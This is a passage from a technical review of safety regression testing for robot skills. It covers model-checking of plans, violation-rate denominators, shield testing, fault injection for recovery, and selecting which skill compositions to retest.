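The FailBench detectors described earlier judged task success rather than danger, and none of the HazardArena hazards involved deciding whether a child could reach a knife. Those results concern related problems, so engineers who want to automate the knife rule will have to label a sample of their own episodes by hand, including some that the judge passed as safe. They should also use the same judge for both versions of the skill, because changing the judge and the skill together makes the comparison impossible to interpret.

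### Checking a plan before the robot moves

All of these checks need a run to inspect, but a model checker can be used before the robot runs. It searches an abstract description of a plan for a sequence of steps that would break a rule, and returns the sequence it finds as a counterexample. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to revise skills written by a language model.

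Each of their skills has a contract containing the safety rules that apply to every skill, a rule for what that skill should do, a template for the planner, and labelling functions that translate commands and sensor readings into statements the checker can use, such as "person observed" or "speed below 0.5". The checker first tests whether the skill's own rule is compatible with the general rules. A language model then writes a plan from the template, software converts the plan into a state machine, and the established model checker NuSMV tests it against every rule. If a rule fails, the software converts the counterexample into a short message naming that rule, and a language model revises the contract. The models' weights do not change during this process.

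In one example, a drone had to fly in a square and stay below 10 metres. Under its first plan, it climbed at 1 metre per second for ten seconds, reaching the limit. Yang and colleagues note that it would have risen slightly further before the next command arrived. The revision changed one line to halve the climbing speed. In another example, a wheeled robot stopped when it observed a person or an obstacle and never moved again. This satisfied the safety rules but broke the skill's own rule, which required the robot to resume once the way was clear. After ten revisions, it waited for the person to leave and then drove on.

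The compatibility test seems weaker than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues describe it catching a skill that required the robot to move forward after observing a person, when a general rule required it to stop. But they define the test as a search for any execution that satisfies both rules, and an execution in which nobody appears satisfies both. To catch the conflict, the test would have to search only executions in which a person appears, and include a constraint that the robot cannot stop and move forward at once.

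Yang and colleagues tested 400 plans for a Clearpath Jackal ground robot and a PX4 quadcopter against 11 rules. They report 97.2% compliance, although one comparison in the paper gives 96.6%. The best fine-tuning baseline reached 93.5%. Revising a skill took under 20 minutes and fewer than 100 samples. Compliance means the average fraction of rules that a plan satisfies, which is generally higher than the share of plans that satisfy them all. If each plan faced five rules and no plan broke more than one, 97.2% compliance would mean that 14% of plans contained a violation. The team ran some skills on the real robots, but the compliance figure comes from checking plans.

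The checker can only find violations that its abstract model can represent. A language model writes the labelling functions, and nobody verifies them. In one faulty version, the function for the drone's speed left out vertical movement, so a command of (0.8, 0.6, −0.5) had a calculated speed of 1.0 and passed a limit of 1, although the true speed was 1.12. Yang and colleagues compared the generated functions with handwritten ones and found that the final scores differed by less than 1%. Errors therefore seem uncommon, but an average over many rules could hide one rule whose check never works.

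Even a correct labelling function may use inputs that don't match what is happening. For the ground robot's speed, it uses the last commanded speed, so the checker would not flag the robot for rolling down a ramp. "Person observed" depends on a camera-based detector, which may miss someone. The method also assumes that skills run one at a time. It suits skills written as programs, because an engineer can recheck every rule after each edit, but a retrained network has no plan for the checker to examine.

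### What to divide by

An unsafe action rate can't be interpreted without its denominator. A tester can divide violating actions by all actions, episodes with a violation by all episodes, or violations by hours of operation. In the following invented test, the robot takes ten actions a second and no episode contains more than one violation.

| Invented test | Incumbent | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
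| Episodes | 100, each 30 seconds | 100, each 20 seconds |
| Violations | 2, each lasting 30 actions | 6, each lasting 5 actions |
| Violating actions | 60 of 30,000 (0.20%) | 30 of 20,000 (0.15%) |
| Episodes with a violation | 2% | 6% |
| Violations per hour | 2.4 | 10.8 |

The candidate is safer per action but three times as dangerous per episode. It is four and a half times as dangerous per hour because it also works faster. A person standing beside the robot all day would care most about the hourly rate. The rate per action is particularly misleading for impacts, which are brief. *SafeVLA-Bench* found that, among tabletop episodes that broke a force limit, the median longest stretch above the limit was a single control step. Objects knocked out of place usually stayed there for more than 40 steps. A rate per action would therefore give the displaced object over 40 times the weight of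 the blow.

Huang and colleagues use a fourth denominator, the number of occasions on which a rule applied. An update that helps a robot pick up more objects may increase the number of drops even if each grasp is as secure as before. Dividing drops by grasps removes this effect. In their simulated kitchen tasks, collisions were the most frequent violation, but releases that left an object unsettled were about as likely per occasion. The risk per occasion also rose from about 0.03 in short tasks to about 0.075 in long ones. One occasion can produce several violations, so the rate can exceed 1. The rate for touching clean things after raw food ranged from 1.15 to 1.96, partly because the contamination is scripted into the tasks.

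An update can also lower all these counts by making the robot do less. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore reports a "vacuous-safe" share, the share of episodes in which the arm never touches anything relevant to the task.

### How bad, and how close

Counting also treats a light touch and a heavy blow alike. *SafeVLA-Bench* measures the depth of a violation with a formula that, for a contact force $f$ above the 200-newton limit, becomes

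$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{f - 200}{200}\right)$$

A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. Other rules have their own scales, because newtons and degrees can't be compared directly. The benchmark gives each episode its worst score, then averages the scores over all episodes. The choice of scale is a judgement about severity. A force of 400 newtons and a cup tilted by 30 degrees both score 1, but they wouldn't necessarily do equal harm.

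Engineers can also weight each kind of violation by its likely harm and add up the results. The total is convenient, but they can easily adjust the weights until the candidate passes. A better total can also hide an increase in serious violations. If bruising someone counts as 50 and moving a salt shaker counts as 1, a candidate that bruises one more person but moves 60 fewer salt shakers has a better total. It is safer to fix the weights before the test and report serious violations separately.

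Near misses are also worth recording. A tester might define one as an episode whose smallest margin is positive but below 10 newtons. Near misses may be more common than violations, so a rise in them could show up in a shorter test, which matters because rare events require so many trials. They work best for quantities that change gradually, such as the distance to a person. Force is a poor candidate because *SafeVLA-Bench* found little gradual loss of margin before its force violations, with the arm usually well within the limit until it hit something.

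### Success and violation together

Each episode either succeeds or fails, with or without a violation, so every result falls into one of four cells. The table below compares $\pi_0$ with its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ on 900 simulated kitchen episodes each, using the same tasks and starting conditions. The percentages are calculated from the rates that *SafeVLA-Bench* reports.

| $\pi_0$ → $\pi_{0.5}$ | No violation | Violation |
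| --- | --- | --- |
| Task succeeded | 20.1% → 22.5% | 12.3% → 19.8% |
| Task failed | 24.0% → 28.7% | 43.6% → 29.0% |

The newer model looks better on both usual totals. Its success rate rose from 32.4% to 42.3%, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 55.9% to 48.8%. Its violations were also less severe on average. But 7.5 of the 9.9 points of added success came from episodes in which the robot broke a rule. The overall improvement in safety came from failed episodes, which contained far fewer violations than before.

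Whether that counts as a safety regression depends on how people use and supervise the robot. If people stay near it whether or not it succeeds, the drop in total violations is what matters. If an operator watches for failures and intervenes, the unsafe successes are more worrying, because nobody has a reason to investigate them. An engineer with only a success rate and a violation rate could not tell these cases apart.

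### With the shield off and on

If a robot has a shield, testers need to count both the violations it commits in a simulator with the shield switched off (attempted violations) and those that still occur with the shield on (executed violations).

As an invented example, suppose an update raises attempted violations from 10 to 100 per 1,000 episodes, and the shield blocks 95% of them. Executed violations then rise from 0.5 to 5 per 1,000. In a test of 100 episodes with the shield on, the engineers would probably see none from the old version and might well see none from the updated one. With the shield off, they would see about one from the old version and ten from the updated one, and would know that the robot now relies much more on its shield. The shield's log of blocked actions can't replace the shield-off test, because blocking an action changes where the robot goes next.

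Testing only with the shield off would be no better, because it would not show where the shield has gaps or whether the robot can still work under it. A shield that only refuses actions may leave the robot in the same place, proposing the same action again. Pham's navigation guard, described earlier, avoids this. When it predicts a collision, it vetoes the step, moves the agent along an obstacle-free path and then returns control to the unchanged policy.

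### The shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues built a shield for six simulated tasks with robot arms, and later found by reading the code that it had blocked every action. The shield had done very well on their initial measures, which were how many violations it prevented, how many actions it blocked and how long each check took. They did not at first record whether the robot completed its task.

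There were two separate faults. The first was that a keep-out zone lay in the middle of the area the arm had to cross. The configuration file defined the zone as a box extending 5 centimetres from the origin of the coordinate system in each direction, and the shield added a safety margin that extended it to 13 centimetres. The second was that whenever the gripper was inside this box, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros, including the command to the gripper's fingers, so an arm that entered the box could not move out.

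The second fault was that the test program looked up the gripper's position under a name that the simulator's software never filled in, so it always used the default position of (0, 0, 0). The shield therefore ran its checks as if the gripper were at the origin, which was inside the keep-out box. The arm was never actually there.

Qin and colleagues then retested the shield with the correct positions. They ran 50 episodes per task with the shield off and 50 with it on, and inserted bursts of deliberately unsafe commands to move too fast, head for the edge of the workspace and push down hard.

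| Task | Policy | Violations, off → on | Success, off → on | Commands replaced with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick | random | 7,806 → 0 | 0% → 0% | 100.0% |
| Place | random | 9,165 → 70 | 0% → 0% | 97.9% |
| Stack | trained | 10,072 → 0 | 0% → 0% | 99.8% |
| Nut assembly | random | 8,469 → 152 | 0% → 0% | 98.0% |
| Place three objects | random | 8,847 → 0 | 0% → 0% | 100.0% |
| Two-armed peg insertion | trained | 6,099 → 3,973 | 2% → 0% | 75.1% |

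Violations fell by 98% to 100% on the five one-armed tasks, but the robot completed no task with the shield on. On the two-armed task, violations fell by only 34.9% because the shield monitored just one arm. Correcting the position had made no practical difference because the misplaced zone alone was enough to stop the robot. The experiment cannot show how much damage the position fault would do with the zone in the right place.

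The success column is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the tasks used randomly initialised policies that could not have succeeded anyway, and the trained policy for stacking also failed every time without the shield. Only peg insertion ever succeeded without the shield, and its 2% success rate was one episode out of 50. The last column is much stronger evidence, because a robot cannot do useful work when at least three-quarters of the commands it receives are zeros. Adding a success rate to the original test would therefore not have been enough, because the engineers also needed a policy that could complete the task without the shield.

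Qin and colleagues identify two assertions (automatic checks that halt a program when a condition is false) that would have caught the faults. The first checks that the configured limits allow a trajectory the engineers already know is good. Replaying a recording of one successful grasp through the shield would have exposed the zone. The second checks that the state given to the shield matches the state the simulator reports, and it would have failed at the first step. Both require little enough computation to run after every update.

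Tests can also check whether the shield ran at all. In one system, the designers had described the shield as mediating every interaction between the robot and its environment, but the training code never connected it, so it was inactive throughout the training of the skills it was supposed to govern. This is one team's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. A shield that does run can still get a perfect score by blocking every action if it is judged only by the violations it prevents.

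### Which benchmarks can be rerun on each version

A benchmark is useful for regression testing if engineers can run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, from the same starting conditions, without changing either version. Most of the recent safety benchmarks for robots were designed to compare different models, and they meet these conditions to different degrees. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates hazardous scenes automatically and includes 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. *SafeVLA-Bench* describes VLA-Arena (2025), which adds up a safety cost over each run, and OopsieVerse (2026), which estimates physical damage to objects on a scale from 0 to 100.

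| Benchmark | What it measures | Use on each new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* | Eight kinds of physical violation, with their depth | Good: existing tasks, fixed starting conditions, no retraining |
| *SafeManip* | Ten rules over time, per occasion | Good: existing tasks, released code |
| *MANIGUARD* | Success and violation jointly, and inactivity | Possible, but may require fine-tuning on its 200 tasks |
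| *LIBERO-Safety* | Physical and semantic hazards | Possible, but may require fine-tuning, and its success rate already includes safety |
| HazardArena | Completion of dangerous instructions | Suits refusal rules; needs its own paired tasks |
| VLA-Arena | Accumulated safety cost | Needs its own tasks |
| OopsieVerse | Damage to objects | Needs a damage model added to the simulator |
| VLN-SAFE (Pham) | Collisions during navigation | Suits robots that follow directions, not arms |

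If engineers have to fine-tune the candidate on a benchmark's tasks before it can attempt them, they test a modified copy, and the version they plan to release may behave differently.

*SafeVLA-Bench* and *SafeManip* come closest to a ready-made regression test, but some of their tasks would be useless for this. In one *SafeVLA-Bench* task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every model broke a rule, so a worse candidate could not raise the rate of unsafe success. Engineers would first have to decide whether the rule is too strict or the task unavoidably rough. The choice of limits affects other tasks less. When *SafeVLA-Bench* rescored the same episodes with moderately different limits, the safest model stayed the same in most cases, although changing the force limit altered the models' ranking more than changing the other limits did.

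A benchmark also loses some of its value as a test once engineers train on it. *SafeVLA-Bench* used its violation labels to fine-tune $\pi_{0.5}$, which raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test episodes had new starting conditions but used the same rules as training. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned those eight kinds of rule, but little evidence of how it handles hazards the rules omit. For instance, the simulated scenes contain no people, so the score doesn't measure how either version behaves around a child.

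Both benchmarks read object positions and contacts directly from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate them from cameras and force sensors, and Huang and colleagues point out that engineers would need to measure how much errors in these estimates affect the monitors. *SafeVLA-Bench* also warns that its physics engine smooths brief impacts, which makes the simulated force readings unreliable. It reports only a small pilot on a real arm, in which people labelled videos for two of the eight kinds of violation. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

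## Testing whether the robot still recovers from failures

Counting violations measures how often a robot breaks a rule, but not what it does after something goes wrong. A robot that has dropped a glass may pick it up, stop and ask for help, or keep pouring onto the table. Ordinary test runs include few such failures, and fewer as the robot's skills improve. If a grasp fails in 20% of episodes, 100 test runs give the robot about 20 chances to recover. If retraining cuts the failure rate to 4%, the same test gives it about four, so engineers might not notice if the robot lost much of its ability to recover.

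In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a study of a small robot arm, a policy named ACT succeeded in 15 episodes of moving a pen. It had only three chances to recover from a mistake and recovered in none. A policy that recovers half the time would also score zero out of three in one of every eight such tests.

Robots that fail more often get more practice at recovering. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested AI agents that control robots directly and found that an average of 54.9% of successful episodes across 12 benchmarks contained at least one failed action. Normal runs of such a system therefore exercise recovery, but least in skills that already work well.

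Normal success doesn't predict recovery very well either. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started six simulated policies from situations in which a run had already gone wrong. The policy with the highest normal success rate, 98.83%, completed the task from 48.00% of these situations, while $\pi_{0.5}$, with a normal success rate of 94.17%, completed it from 64.40%. These figures allow a comparison between the policies but don't estimate how often either would recover in service, because the researchers kept only situations of medium difficulty.

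### Running a fault-injection test

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, so the tester doesn't have to wait for one. The tester first chooses the faults and decides what counts as a safe response to each.

| Fault | One way to cause it | A safe response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped object | Open the gripper during a lift | Stop, find the object, then grasp it again or ask for help |
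| Blocked path | Put a box on the planned route | Go around it or stop short |
| Sensor noise | Add random errors to measured positions | Slow down, or stop if the position is too uncertain |
| Actuator delay | Carry out each command late | Slow down enough to stay in control |
| Person entering | Move a simulated person into the workspace | Slow down or stop until the person has left |

A written specification of the faults lets the tester repeat them on every version. In *FailSafe* (2025), a configuration file lists the kinds of fault, their size and the stages of the task at which they may occur. The simulator fault injector in *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) also sets whether a fault starts suddenly or gradually and whether it goes away. The mix of faults should resemble real failures. *CARE* (2026) trains recovery on evenly spread disturbances but tests it on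 faults drawn from failures that policies produced.

The tester then chooses when to trigger the fault, preferably tying it to an event in the task so that it occurs at the same point for every version. If the gripper always opens five seconds into the run, a faster candidate may already have put the object down. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) hold the gripper open for about a second just as the robot begins to grasp.

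Both versions should face the same situation. *RoboRecover* does this by resetting the simulator, replaying the recorded actions that led to the failure, and then letting the policy under test take over. The researchers kept a situation only if the replay put the gripper and the objects within 2 millimetres of their original positions.

The test result also depends on which policy's failures the tester collects. On one of the two simulators in *RoboRecover*, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations taken from their own failed runs, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. At least part of this gap is a selection effect, since each situation came from a run that its source policy had failed. If engineers collect failures only from the incumbent, the candidate will tend to look better even when it isn't. They should collect failures from both versions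 or from neither.

A test that starts the robot in a failed state doesn't check whether it can notice a mistake during its own run. A full test therefore also injects faults into complete runs of each version. These runs are less controlled, but they include the states that the candidate reaches through its own actions.

The tester should then check that the fault really happened. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) set a simulator to delay a robot's view of the scene by up to 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested the scene, so every setting, from mild to severe, produced the same half-second delay.

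Joy also gave two planners, a language model and a hand-written script, the same faults and random seeds. Each completed 33 of 60 episodes when the faults affected the robot's sensing, grip or reach. Another fault corrupted the text of the plan. The script never used that text format, so the fault could not affect it, and it succeeded in all 15 episodes while the language model succeeded in none. In a regression test, a fault could likewise affect only one of the two systems if the candidate receives its sensor data or commands through a different interface from the incumbent.

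### What to measure

The tester scores both versions on the same six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Time to detect | Time from the fault to the first alarm or corrective movement |
| Safe endings | Runs that reach a safe state within a time limit, divided by all runs with a fault |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the fault to the safe state, with a separate count of runs that never reach one |
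| Unsafe continuation | Share of detected failures after which the robot still breaks a rule |
| Retries | Attempts at the failed step before the robot succeeds, stops or asks for help |
| Help requests | Share of failures needing a person in which the robot asks, and share of its requests that are necessary |

Which state is safe depends on the task. Stopping is usually safe for an arm that holds an empty cup, but not for one that holds a towel over a lit burner. An episode can also end safely without the robot completing its task. In Joy's 15 episodes with corrupted plans, the software rejected each plan before the arm could act on it. The language model scored 0% on task success, although an engineer would want the software to reject corrupted plans.

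Recovery benchmarks mostly measure whether the robot returns to its task, and they tend to leave out failures that make this impossible. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) shifts objects and grippers on a real robot, but excludes trials in which the object leaves the robot's reach. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure state as one from which the task is still possible. Leaving these failures out makes sense for comparing skill, but a safety test needs them, because the only good outcome in such cases is a safe stop or a call for help.

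Sometimes the robot has no time to respond to a fault, and the harm depends on what it was doing when the fault occurred. Nguyen and colleagues simulated an arm carrying an object along four routes. They ran each route 60 times and made the arm drop the object at a random moment in about a quarter of the runs. They weighted each accident by the importance they had assigned to whatever the object hit. Average harm was highest on the shortest route (5.6) and lowest on the longest (0.27). The exact figures are uncertain because each route had only about 15 drops, but a retrained skill that takes a shorter route could finish sooner and do more damage when the robot drops something.

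The time limit for recovery can change which system looks better. In *AgentRoboCritic*, agents on one benchmark recovered from 41% of failed actions within ten actions and from 57% by the end of the episode. On another benchmark, the figures were 25% and 63%. A short limit is better for testing failures that need a quick recovery, such as a hot pan on the floor.

Detection time is hard to define for a robot without a separate failure detector. The policy in *RePO-VLA* produces ordinary and corrective movements in the same way, so the tester has to look for the first corrective movement. Many policies choose several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before it observes the scene again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that recovery generally got worse as they increased the number of actions from 4 to 32. At an assumed 20 actions a second, that increase would lengthen the time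 between observations from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. An update that lengthens these sequences may make movement smoother but also leave the robot pushing against an obstacle for longer.

*FAR* (2026) reports that a policy tends to repeat the same mistake after a failure, and each repetition can push the object further out of place. More retries are therefore not always better, so the tester should count them separately for runs that end safely and runs that don't.

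Tests should measure both how often the robot asks for help and how often it completes the task by itself, because a robot can ask too rarely or too often. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot on which a vision-language model watches for failures, chooses a recovery skill and checks whether it worked. A person takes over if no trained skill applies or the attempt fails. While the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round of training to none of seven in the fourth. A broken failure detector would also stop the requests, but the number of episodes the robot completed by itself rose from one of eight to six of seven.

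### When success rises and recovery falls

If $s$ is the share of tasks that succeed and $r$ is the share of failures that end safely, the number of unsafe endings per 1,000 tasks is

$$U = 1000\,(1-s)(1-r)$$

Suppose retraining raises a robot's success rate from 90% to 95% but lowers the share of failures that end safely from 90% to 60%.

| Per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Incumbent | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
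| Successes | 900 | 950 |
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Failures that end safely | 90 | 30 |
| Unsafe endings | 10 | 20 |

The candidate fails half as often as the incumbent but has twice as many unsafe endings, 20 compared with 10. It would match the incumbent's 10 if it ended 80% of its failures safely. At 85%, it would have only 7.5 unsafe endings and be safer overall, even though it would still recover less reliably than the incumbent, which ends 90% of its failures safely.

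In 100 normal runs, the engineers could expect one unsafe ending from the incumbent and two from the candidate, and they could learn almost nothing from so small a difference. If they injected a fault into each of 100 runs, and each version recovered from the same share of faults as in normal runs, they could expect 10 unsafe endings from the incumbent and 40 from the candidate.

A fault-injection test can't provide the total by itself, because the tester decides how often each fault occurs. For faults of several kinds, the calculation becomes

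$$U = 1000\sum_k f_k\,(1-r_k)$$

where $f_k$ is the share of tasks in which failure $k$ occurs during normal work, and $r_k$ is the share of those failures that end safely. Injection gives an estimate of $r_k$, while $f_k$ has to come from operating records. The engineers need a separate $f_k$ for each version, since the candidate may drop fewer objects and get stuck more often.

### Recovery before and after an update

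The most useful experiment would be to retrain a skill for an ordinary reason, such as making it faster, and measure recovery before and after. Published comparisons mostly cover updates meant to improve recovery. Qin and colleagues compare recovery between versions, but they deliberately impaired it in some of their simulated candidates.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* contains the clearest pair of measurements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran six policies on simulated tabletop tasks and collected 2,178 situations in which something had gone wrong without anyone planting a fault. They then trained two models with and without human demonstrations of recovery.

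| Model | Normal success, without → with | Recovery, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 96.6% | 20.8% → 25.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.5% → 87.2% | 17.8% → 21.2% |

For the first model, recovery and normal success moved in opposite directions. The effect was stronger on the largest set of tasks, where recovery rose from 19.3% to 23.6% while normal success fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. A promotion gate based only on normal success could have rejected an update that improved recovery.

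The extra training had little effect on normal runs, even though those also contain mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned what to do in a failed scene but not how to recognise one while carrying out a task. In support of this, just showing OpenVLA-OFT an image of the scene at the start of the task raised its recovery rate to 26.8%, slightly more than the extra training did. The hardest failures were those in which the robot first had to move something that blocked the task. On the largest set of tasks, none of the six models recovered from any of these.

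*RePO-VLA* provides weak evidence that recovery got worse on a real robot. Liufu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot in two stages and tested it after each stage on four tasks, with ten trials per task and condition. In half of the trials, a person disturbed the robot or the objects. Between the first stage and the second, successes went from 17 to 16 out of 40 without a disturbance and from 15 to 12 out of 40 with one. When the robot poured water, successes fell from six to five out of ten without a disturbance and from six to three with one. A larger drop under disturbance would worry a safety tester, but differences this small could easily be chance. With four times as much recovery data, the robot poured water successfully in nine of ten normal trials and eight of ten disturbed ones.

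The same experiments show that recovery data can damage ordinary performance. When Liufu and colleagues added complete recordings of mistakes and their corrections to the towel-folding training data, the success rate under normal conditions fell from 40% to 0%. A policy that copies such a recording learns the mistake along with the correction. When they cut out the mistakes and kept only the corrections, the success rate returned to 40%.

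Other systems leave the policy alone and add recovery around it. In *CarryOn* (2026), a recovery skill raised task completion from 32.08% to 50.00% on 770 recorded failure states, but the experimenters triggered the skill themselves, so they did not test failure detection. In Recova's real-robot trials, 80 at each step, further training of the task policy raised success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Because the recovery skills were on only in the last step, these figures can't show whether the earlier training made recovery easier or harder. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% after robots learned from their own failures. This overall rate doesn't show whether the robots made fewer mistakes or recovered from them better.

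### When the recovery skill is itself learned

Recovery and prevention can be skills in the library like any others, so engineers can also retrain or replace them. *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation* (Ak, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023) describes an early example. A robot had one skill for stirring a bowl and three others that kept the bowl from sliding, overturning or spilling. It learned each prevention skill separately in simulation.

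Each prevention skill has its own risk estimate, such as how far the bowl has moved. The skill takes over when the estimate crosses one threshold and returns control when it crosses another. The gap between the thresholds keeps the robot from switching rapidly between skills. If several risks are high at once, a fixed priority order determines which skill runs.

Recovery skills can interfere with one another. In one run, the robot was pushing a displaced bowl back into place when the push began to tip it over. The skill for handling overturning interrupted, steadied the bowl and returned control to the sliding skill. Stirring resumed only after that. Testing the sliding skill alone, or with the wrong order of priority, could have ended with an overturned bowl.

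Ak and colleagues also trained a single skill to stir and avoid all three failures. It had slightly fewer failures than the separate skills, but mainly because it moved the spoon back and forth in a narrow area and hardly stirred. The separate skills were easier to extend. While the bowl was fixed to the table, the library needed only a skill for spilling, and when the researchers released the bowl, they added skills for sliding and overturning. The overturning skill also worked when the robot was pushing an object instead of stirring. The sliding skill pushes a bowl from the inside, so it may be useless for objects that aren't containers.

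Updating the main skill can make an unchanged prevention skill fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bowl starts 8 centimetres from the table's edge. The prevention skill takes over once the bowl has slid 5 centimetres, and needs two seconds to stop it. If the current stirring skill makes the bowl slide at 1 centimetre a second, the bowl stops at 7 centimetres. If a faster candidate makes it slide at 3 centimetres a second, the bowl reaches the edge one second after the prevention skill takes over, so the threshold that worked for the current skill is too high for the candidate.

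What the engineers need to retest therefore depends on which part they changed:

| What changed | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| Main skill | Its recovery skills, starting from the failures it now produces, and whether it can resume the task afterwards |
| Recovery or prevention skill | Every task that can call it, including its own violations and the state it leaves behind |
| Failure detector or threshold | Missed failures, late detections and needless interruptions of normal runs |
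| Order of priority | Runs in which two or more risks arise together |
| Gripper or other hardware | Every recovery that relies on its reach, grip or force |

A failure detector may need retesting even when nobody has edited it. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) distinguishes detectors that ask a separate vision-language model to judge the run from detectors that use signals from the policy itself. Retraining the policy can change those signals and leave the alarm threshold too high.

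Recovery skills need their own safety tests. One revised skill in *CarryOn* shifts the grasp height by −2 centimetres, has the robot look at the scene again and allows up to three attempts. The revisions improved recovery on a real robot. But if the shift lowers the gripper, it could press the fingers into the table when the object is flat, up to three times in a row. A tester should measure contact forces during the recovery as well as check whether the robot got the object back.

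Some systems train recovery into the robot's policy instead of keeping it as a separate skill. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent develops recovery programs in simulation, and the policy then trains on runs of those programs, mixed in equal parts with the original demonstrations to limit forgetting. The updated policy works without the agent. Because recovery is stored in the policy's weights, engineers would need to repeat all the fault tests each time they retrain the policy.

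## Choosing which skill combinations to retest

An updated skill can disrupt the unchanged skills around it, so engineers have to test whole compositions, and the number of compositions grows quickly with the number of steps and skill versions. If a task has four steps (reach, grasp, lift and place) and the library holds four versions of the skill for each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 compositions, and each version of the grasp skill appears in 64 of them. Retesting those 64 at 100 episodes each would take 6,400 episodes. Engineers may keep fewer old versions, but many tasks have more steps. With ten steps and two versions of each skill, there are 1,024 compositions, and each version appears in 512 of them.

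### What software testers can rule out

In software development, regression test selection means rerunning only the tests that an edit could affect. Developers call a selection method "safe" if it keeps every test that could expose a fault in the new version. This meaning of "safe" is unrelated to whether the program can hurt anyone.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) presents a method and proves that, under certain conditions, it leaves out no test that could reveal a fault. The method builds a control-flow graph of each version of the program, mapping the orders in which its statements can run. It compares the two graphs to find where the code has changed, then selects the tests that execute the changed code. A test that never reaches an edit runs the same instructions as before, so it should give the same result if nothing else has changed.

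The same reasoning partly applies to robots. If every skill has its own network, the tester can skip the 192 compositions that never call the retrained grasp skill. The tester can't narrow down the remaining 64 in the same way, because they all run the retrained network, and its weights have no separate branches that some compositions use and others avoid. If the skills share one network, the tester can't safely skip any composition.

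Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic-Probe Governance for Skill Updates in Compositional Robot Policies*, tried a selector modelled on Ekstazi, a software tool that reruns the tests that depend on changed files. The selector chose nothing when it checked source code for changes, because every version used the same training code. When it checked the weight files instead, it chose every affected composition, because each retrained version has a different file. Neither result helps a tester decide which compositions to run first.

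### A swap, a probe and a selector

Qin and colleagues therefore select tests by measuring what each skill does. They worked entirely in simulation, mainly on a task in which a two-armed robot inserts a peg into a hole. For each of the task's four phases, they trained four versions of the skill by reinforcement learning, changing only the random seed. An update in their experiments replaces one of these versions with another. They planted no faults, but they also didn't fine-tune a skill already in use. They expect real updates to change behaviour more smoothly than these replacements do.

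To measure the effect of an update, they use a paired swap. They replace one skill in a composition $C$, giving a new composition $C'$, and run both from the same starting states. If $y_i$ is 1 when the robot succeeds from starting state $i$ and 0 when it fails, the change in success over $N$ paired episodes is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i(C') - y_i(C)\big]$$

The pairing means that neither version can look better merely because it started with the peg closer to the hole.

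An update causes a regression fault if the composition succeeds less often afterwards. Each of the four phases has four versions, and any version can replace any other, which gives 12 possible updates per phase and 48 in total. Qin and colleagues labelled each update from 100 paired episodes and counted even a small drop in success as a fault. They counted 24 of the 48 updates as faults, including one exact tie.

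In full retesting, engineers run the new composition after every update and accept a drop in success rate of up to 5 percentage points. An alternative that requires less testing is the atomic probe, which tests one skill alone. Skill $c$ controls the robot for the entire episode, and its score $q(c)$ is the share of episodes in which it completes the task. Engineers can run the probe once per skill and reuse the score for every composition that contains that skill.

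The selector uses the probe when two scores are far apart and the full composition when they are close. For an incumbent $c$ and a candidate $c'$, it works as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
|q(c')-q(c)| \ge 10 \text{ points}:&\quad \text{accept if } q(c')\ge q(c)-5 \text{ points}\\
|q(c')-q(c)| < 10 \text{ points}:&\quad \text{run } C' \text{ and accept if } \Delta\ge -5 \text{ points}
\end{aligned}$$

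One update replaced a reach skill that succeeded alone in 5% of episodes with one that succeeded in 88%. The selector accepted the update without running the composition, whose success rate did rise, from 16% to 68%. Another update replaced the same original skill with one that succeeded in 3%. The scores were close, so the selector ran the composition and found that its success rate fell from 16% to 13%. It accepted the update because the drop was within the tolerance, although the reference label counted the drop as a fault.

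### The dominant skill

One reach skill scored 88.0%, while none of the other 15 skills scored above 32.0%. Qin and colleagues call this skill's influence on compositions the dominant-skill effect. In the table below, A to D are the four versions, and each row combines the grasp, lift and place skills from one version with different reach skills.

| Composition success | Reach A | Reach B | Reach C | Reach D |
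| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach skill alone | 5% | 3% | 27% | 88% |
| Other skills from A | 16% | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| Other skills from B | 29% | 19% | 48% | 74% |
| Other skills from C | 8% | 0% | 31% | 77% |
| Other skills from D | 17% | 12% | 40% | 71% |

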